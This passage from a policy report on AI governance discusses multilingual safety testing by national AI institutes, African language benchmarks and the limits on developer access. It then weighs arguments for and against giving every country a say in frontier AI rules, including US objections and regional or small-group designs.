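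It also matters which countries are not members. India isn't, so the network graded Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute. These were two of the three languages in which the AI graders did worst. Indian staff would have had more reason to insist on a fix, though the records don't show that they would have achieved one.

### Tests outside the network

Singapore also tried red-teaming, a different approach in which many more people took part and deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a challenge with the organisation Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries drew over 1,000 biased stereotypes out of language models in regional languages. This shows that the faults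 exist, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. The two methods complement each other because local people can find faults that a translated English test set would miss.

African researchers have run their own evaluations, mostly of how well models work in African languages. Adan and colleagues examined twelve projects about Africa from 2022 to 2025, four of them led from outside Africa. The broadest, AfroBench, covers 64 languages. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, built AfroBench and also Uhura, which tests truthfulness and science questions in six languages. Vukosi Marivate, who co-wrote an early Masakhane paper, is now a member of the UN Scientific Panel, so the Panel had some experience to draw on when its November brief stressed testing in a country's own languages.

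Many of these projects depended on the companies they were testing. The Uhura team used free credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI's models, and several team members worked at the company. There is no sign that this changed the results, but the team could see only the models' answers, and OpenAI could have ended its access. Only two of the twelve projects, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, controlled both their design and their resources. Neither tested a frontier model; the Ugandan team studied speech recognition and the South African team studied the mood of tweets.

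### What came of the tests

The clearest effect was on the third exercise. Japan's institute had recommended that people grade answers without seeing the AI grader's verdict, and Singapore moved those verdicts to a separate sheet. It also used two AI graders instead of one. This is a rare documented case of a country outside the frontier improving a shared method. Singapore put the second exercise's prompts and measures on Moonshot, where any government can use them.

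Frontier developers have at least noticed this work. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up, cites Singapore's challenge as evidence of cultural blind spots. It also cites the second exercise's findings on jailbreaks and AI graders. The brief says that exercise translated over 6,000 prompts into ten languages, which overstates its size about tenfold, because 6,000 is the total across all the languages.

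A citation doesn't show that a developer has changed its release process. If a developer had adopted the method, its safety documents would probably report results for Kiswahili or Telugu, checked by native speakers. The institutes also gave up some leverage by calling the models "Model A" and "Model B" in the published results. Anonymity made it easier to present the exercise as research, but customers can't tell which model is weaker, and neither developer has to explain its model's results.

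The most useful lesson is to check an AI grader against native speakers in each language before relying on it. This would fit into one clause of a technical standard, and the imagined country of eight million could propose it to SC 42, citing two published studies. The network may have lost momentum, since Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the third as of October 2026.

### What limits a country's own tests

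Computing power is less of an obstacle than people often assume, at least for tests of chatbots. The second exercise produced at most about 14,000 answers, which a few rented processors can generate in days. People then had to read them, which would take about 470 hours, or 47 hours per language, if each answer took two minutes. Kenya has many Kiswahili speakers, but its institute has to pay them and train them to grade consistently. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading.

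Tests of cyberattacks are harder, because they need specialists and many long runs. Repeating any test for every new model also takes permanent staff and money. Funding or access ran out for all twelve projects in the African study. Kenya's institute has a standing team and a mandate of several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own dedicated computing power.

The most serious limit is access. None of the African projects could examine a proprietary model's internal workings or test one before release, so their results came too late to affect the decision to release. Britain's institute gets earlier access because developers agree to provide it, and they could stop. Research credits from companies also expire, and researchers must then reapply. During the halt of June 2026, a tester in Nairobi could not have used Fable 5 at all.

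Open models avoid most of this, since nobody can take back a model that a government has already downloaded. That is a good reason to test them first, especially as many poorer countries already use them. But faults in open models are harder to fix, because the developer can't repair the copies people already have. The most dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in closed models.

### Systems already in use

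Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the safety institutes, like the International AI Safety Report, neglect systems already in use. In one audit, their organisation examined a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk of harm, and found that it mostly detected poverty. The audit report was finished in 2020 but has never been published. In Buenos Aires, court-appointed experts found that the police had used a facial recognition system to look up more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives it was meant for. The system was declared unconstitutional.

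The objection is too strong for the joint exercises, in which the institutes tested for everyday harms such as phishing, tax evasion and leaked bank details. But they tested general models on a platform in Singapore. A model can refuse in perfect Kiswahili to help with fraud and still do badly when a ministry uses it to decide who gets a benefit, because the result depends on the ministry's data and on what officials do with the model's answer.

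Such an audit can be done without a frontier laboratory or the consent of a developer in California, but it needs the consent of whoever runs the system, which is often the government. Amnesty International tried to audit an Indian state's system for matching welfare records and was refused access. Governments that complain about closed American models could start by opening their own systems to auditors.

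## Arguments for and against including every country in governing advanced AI

Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks for the third joint test, yet Kenya has no vote on the rules that the models' developers must follow. People who want more "inclusion" in AI governance can mean at least four things:

- a say over goals, such as whether an agreement on safety should also spread computing power
- a seat in scientific review, where experts judge what the evidence shows
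- a vote on rules, which can pass or block a text
- access to benefits, from chatbots and chips to training

A country can have one of these without the others. Britain helped test Fable 5 before its release, but British users still lost access to the model in June along with everyone else. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Oxford Martin School, likewise treats "voice" and "access" as separate problems.

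### Arguments for including every country

The moral argument for giving every country a say is that people should have a say in decisions that could seriously affect their lives, and companies and governments in two countries are making such decisions about AI for nearly everyone. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for the research group GovAI from before the Bletchley summit, Adan gives the example of a system that can spread misinformation anywhere once a developer in one country releases it. In *New Global Governance Window*, Wiaterek borrows an idea from the economist Amartya Sen and calls exclusion from rule-making a form of "unfreedom", which would make it a loss even if the rules turn out well.

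The best argument against giving every affected country a vote is that people don't usually get to vote on a decision just because it affects them. American interest rates affect borrowers in Nairobi, who have no say in them. Governments also don't always represent their citizens, and one that jails its critics mostly represents itself. These arguments are stronger against giving countries a vote on rules than against giving them a say over goals. They are also weaker for catastrophic risks, because people in Malawi couldn't opt out of a pandemic that a model in California helped to start.

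A more practical argument is about compliance:

1. AI capabilities that few countries have today will spread as development gets cheaper.
2. For some dangers, one country without effective rules can put everyone at risk.
3. Countries are more likely to follow rules that they helped to write.
4. So the leading countries should include the others early.

Adan's example is biological design tools, AI systems that need relatively little computing power and could help someone design a weapon. If one country fails to stop the publication of a dangerous tool, other countries' controls may be useless. Chesterman adds that companies tend to look for permissive jurisdictions.

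The third premise is the weakest. Adan supports it with two failed agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeiting, that major economies negotiated largely among themselves. Countries left out of the talks may well have distrusted both texts, but the agreements failed because of opposition within the economies that negotiated them. France ended the investment talks by pulling out in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

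Some international rules have also spread without early inclusion. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes rules against money laundering, in 1989. It still has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its rules, partly because banks become wary of countries on its public lists. Adan mentions a similar case, the global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries joined after the OECD and G20 had first discussed it. This didn't settle the argument over who should write tax rules, and in 2023 African countries got the UN General Assembly to start work on a separate tax convention, over the objections of most rich countries.

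How many countries need to comply also depends on the rule. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* assesses nine policy areas by whether harms cross borders, firms could move to countries with laxer rules, governments differ in capacity, and national rules need to fit together. Kenya doesn't need China's agreement to regulate how its banks use AI for loans, but a control on dangerous biological tools may need agreement from almost every country.

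Supporters of inclusion also argue that a review with members from every country should find harms that other reviews miss, because people notice the harms around them and most AI safety researchers work in a few rich countries. Okolo and Raji argue that models trained mostly on Western data become standards that other countries have to use, whatever their local conditions. CCG, an Indian university centre, and GNI, an international association that includes technology companies, asked the UN Dialogue to look beyond nuclear and biological risks to harms such as the exploitation of people who label training data (CCG and GNI, 2026).

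But identifying a harm requires researchers who have studied it, and they can do that work without their government having a seat. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes one alternative, a network whose first projects include multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, and guidelines for governments that buy AI. Such a network can publish without permission from any frontier country. A seat in an official review would help mainly by getting ministers to read the results. The argument from knowledge is therefore a good reason to fund research and open scientific reviews, but it does little to justify giving every country a vote.

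The last argument is strategic. If Western governments exclude countries that want a say, a rival will offer them a forum, and the competing bodies could adopt conflicting rules. Including everyone from the start is therefore safer. Adan made this case in 2023, pointing to China's Belt and Road programme and an AI study group among the BRICS countries. China has since founded its own AI organisation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) finds that only this body and an earlier Chinese initiative combine membership open to all with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. The Global Partnership on AI, by contrast, defines itself by its members' shared democratic values.

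Later events have weakened the argument. Governments signed up to China's organisation in the same month that the UN Dialogue met in Geneva, so an open forum didn't stop a rival one from forming. Some governments may have signed up to get training or open models, not because they had been excluded. The warning can also apply to the frontier countries. SSRC's *Priorities for US Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* argues that the United States risks exclusion from the frameworks that will shape AI governance for most of the world's population.

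### Arguments against

Critics of including every country argue that only those who can build frontier models can make them safe. Nearly all of these developers are under American or Chinese jurisdiction, so the critics think an agreement between those two countries matters most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bases a draft treaty on this reasoning. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence and would be the first members of its governing council. The council could later add states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but it is meant to stay small so that it can respond quickly.

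The argument is probably right about which countries have to agree, but their agreement may not be good for the others. The two powers could, for example, restrict other countries' AI development in the name of safety while keeping their own models. A treaty also has to wait until both rivals want one, and a third country may need protection before then. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which control parts of the chip supply, would have a strong claim to join such a treaty, but Malawi would not.

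*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should focus mainly on domestic governance, because opportunities for international cooperation may be brief and a country with working rules of its own will be best placed to use them. It also raises the problem of enforcing worldwide limits on AI without worldwide surveillance. This is a serious problem for any binding global rule, though a requirement to test models before release would mean inspecting only a few developers, not their users.

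Another common objection is that large forums are slow. Each new member brings more objections that the final text has to satisfy, so the text arrives late and contains little. Talks in November 2026 seem to confirm this. The 128 members of a UN weapons convention discussed "killer robots", weapons that choose targets without human control. Nearly 100 wanted a binding treaty soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). After negotiating past four in the morning, the members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, which may not be binding.

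The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the forum's consensus rule let any one country block them. The forum's large membership contributed little to the weakness of the text, since those three countries meeting alone would probably not have produced a stronger one.

A consensus rule tends to produce weak texts because every country has a veto, but under majority voting, countries can pass a text that those with the technology ignore. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU objected, and Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against. The draft had the support of 41% of UN members, and its opponents, who include the home country of most leading developers,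 have little reason to act on it.

Including every country could also leave less time for discussing severe risks. Poorer governments have pressing needs besides frontier safety, and a meeting can only discuss so much, so their demands may crowd out those risks. Danish (2026) sets three priorities for the UN Panel in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, an article for the South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries. The priorities are AI's effects on economies and societies, access and benefit-sharing, and fragmented governance. Danish also wants the Panel to estimate the value of the data that AI companies take from poorer countries, but does not make severe risk from frontier models a separate priority.

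Still, rich countries have dropped severe risk on their own, as France did at the Paris summit. The ministers at Seoul covered both severe risk and development in one text. Countries can also bargain over the two sets of demands. In the ozone talks, poorer countries accepted controls once rich ones agreed to a fund. Similarly, a government could accept strict testing rules in return for a laboratory, if somebody offered to pay for it.

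The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to including every country. Evaluators of a dangerous model need to know what it can do and which security holes it has found. Each additional person who knows this makes a leak more likely, so developers can't safely share everything with 193 governments. Adan and colleagues (2024) describe how frontier states restrict AI because it can be used for both helpful and harmful purposes.

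Developers can often warn others about a danger without revealing how to cause it. For example, a bank in Nairobi needs to know which software to patch, but it doesn't need a working attack on that software. This approach fails when no patch exists yet. It also requires excluded governments to trust a conclusion they can't check, which was their original complaint. Adan and colleagues propose "safety assurance", mechanisms that would address frontier states' security concerns while widening access. Britain's early access to models suggests that developers care more about a tester's skill and reliability than about whether its country builds frontier AI.

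The final objection, made mostly by people who favour inclusion, is that a country's participation makes a rule look legitimate even if the country couldn't change it. Such a country gives its approval, gets nothing in return, and might do better to stay away. CADE's *Civil society oral input calls for inclusive participation* reports one group's demand that participants be able to influence outcomes as well as attend. In June, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) predicted in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that some diplomat in Geneva would say that AI must benefit all of humanity, which almost nobody disputes.

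But staying away rarely gives a country more power. A delegate can record a dissent, meet allies and learn how the process works. The main drawback is the time this takes, which a ministry with three AI specialists might prefer to spend testing the chatbot it is about to buy. Participation also takes money, and Zambia abstained in the November vote partly because, it said, nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue.

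### The US government's objections

American officials have repeatedly opposed global governance of AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI governance must be local and described joining international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A United States statement in the UN's disarmament records calls efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". In September, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "any form of globalist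 regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

Of the several objections in these statements, the one about sovereignty is reasonable against a binding global regulator, but neither the UN Panel nor the Dialogue is one. Other countries have sovereignty concerns too. Kratsios promised his audience AI infrastructure under their own control, saying "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, his government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. The order would not have taken away a country's data centre or open model, but a foreign hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have had no control over whether it kept access.

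A second objection, raised by Kratsios, is that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" isolates developing countries from the AI economy. Most developing countries that voted on the Panel supported it, so they evidently don't expect it to isolate them. The US government also no longer treats all the risks as speculative. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review models before release, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

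The administration also worries about rivals. Its 2025 AI Action Plan complained of "burdensome regulations", of "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition. China is very active in standards bodies, but if the United States leaves a forum for that reason, China will have one less opponent there.

The US government accepts some international cooperation on AI. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but saw possible benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov reports that the administration hadn't yet decided how to do this. The US also offers other countries access to AI's benefits by exporting the technology. Kratsios announced new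 finance programmes for developing countries that buy American AI, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help them use it. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes Helberg's broader alternative to supranational governance, "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies.

### Which objections apply to which kind of inclusion

| Objection | Say over goals | Seat in scientific review | Vote on rules | Access to benefits |
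|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors control the technology | Weak | Doesn't apply | Strong | Doesn't apply |
| Large forums are slow and produce weak texts | Moderate | Weak, if no member has a veto | Strong | Doesn't apply |
| Safety competes with other demands | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak, since access can pay for cooperation |
| Sensitive information can't go to everyone | Weak | Strong for unreleased models | Moderate | Strong for dangerous capabilities |
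| Seats give approval without power | Strong | Moderate | Strong, if developers can ignore the result | Weak |
| The US objection about sovereignty | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Doesn't apply |

These ratings are judgements, but giving every country a vote on rules is clearly the most difficult form of inclusion, and giving each a seat in scientific review is much less difficult. The UN Panel produced its first report quickly, which suggests that wide membership needn't make a review slow. Developers' secrecy limits such a review, but it would limit a panel of Americans without security clearance just as much. The hardest question about access is usually who pays for it.

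### Designs in between

Few people propose giving all 193 governments a vote on every rule, or excluding all but two. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) would strengthen existing institutions and coordination between them, because rivalry and disagreement over priorities hinder anything more ambitious. Three other designs are meant to provide some of the benefits of inclusion with fewer of its drawbacks.

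One option is a small group that admits more countries later. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests two tracks for the summits. In the first, countries with significant abilities in advanced AI would meet under membership criteria that they review periodically. In the second, a broader group would discuss AI's public benefits. The paper concedes that deciding which countries count as "AI-leading" isn't easy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a more ambitious small group, in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI together. It says any such project should be widely accepted as fair and distribute the benefits broadly, which would be hard to achieve if outsiders feared that the members would use the AI against them.

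The case for starting with a small group of countries depends on whether the founders would later admit others on terms the newcomers could accept. Nobody knows whether they would do so for AI, and the record in other fields is mixed. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has spread its rules far more widely than its membership. India has never joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and which India considers discriminatory. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a written condition for joining, such as having a working test institute, than a periodic review by the existing members.

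A second design opens expert review to all countries but leaves rule-making to a few. This resembles the current arrangement, in which the UN Panel reviews the evidence while the EU, California and a few others write rules for frontier developers. Even some American critics of regulation can accept this kind of international review. The National Taxpayers Union's *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role* recommends that the Panel inform governments without dictating to them, and that it report scientific disagreements rather than only the majority view.

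This design works only if the rule-makers use the review. Whether they do is mostly unknown so far, although California's law drew on the International AI Safety Report. Rule-makers could show whether they use it, with fairly little effort, by replying in writing to each main finding and saying what they will do about it. A country without a vote could then at least see whether anyone had considered the harms its experts reported.

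The third design is regional representation, in which bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN speak for their members. This would save a lot of time, since one round of ten-minute speeches would take 32 hours with 193 governments and two and a half hours with 15 regional delegates. Adan and colleagues recommend strengthening regional bodies, and Chatham House wants the UN to link regional and other small coalitions. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House thinks could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.

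The case for sharing a delegate depends on whether neighbours want the same things and can hold that delegate to account. The evidence is partial and mixed. The African Union agreed on an AI strategy with help from dozens of experts across the continent. But in the November vote, Mexico supported the Russian draft and Paraguay opposed it, so a single Latin American delegate would have misrepresented one of them. Countries could also form groups around a shared problem, as small island states in three oceans did to push for a 1.5°C limit on warming. Governments whose citizens speak languages that developers neglect could send one well-prepared delegate to ask for AI systems to be tested in all those languages.
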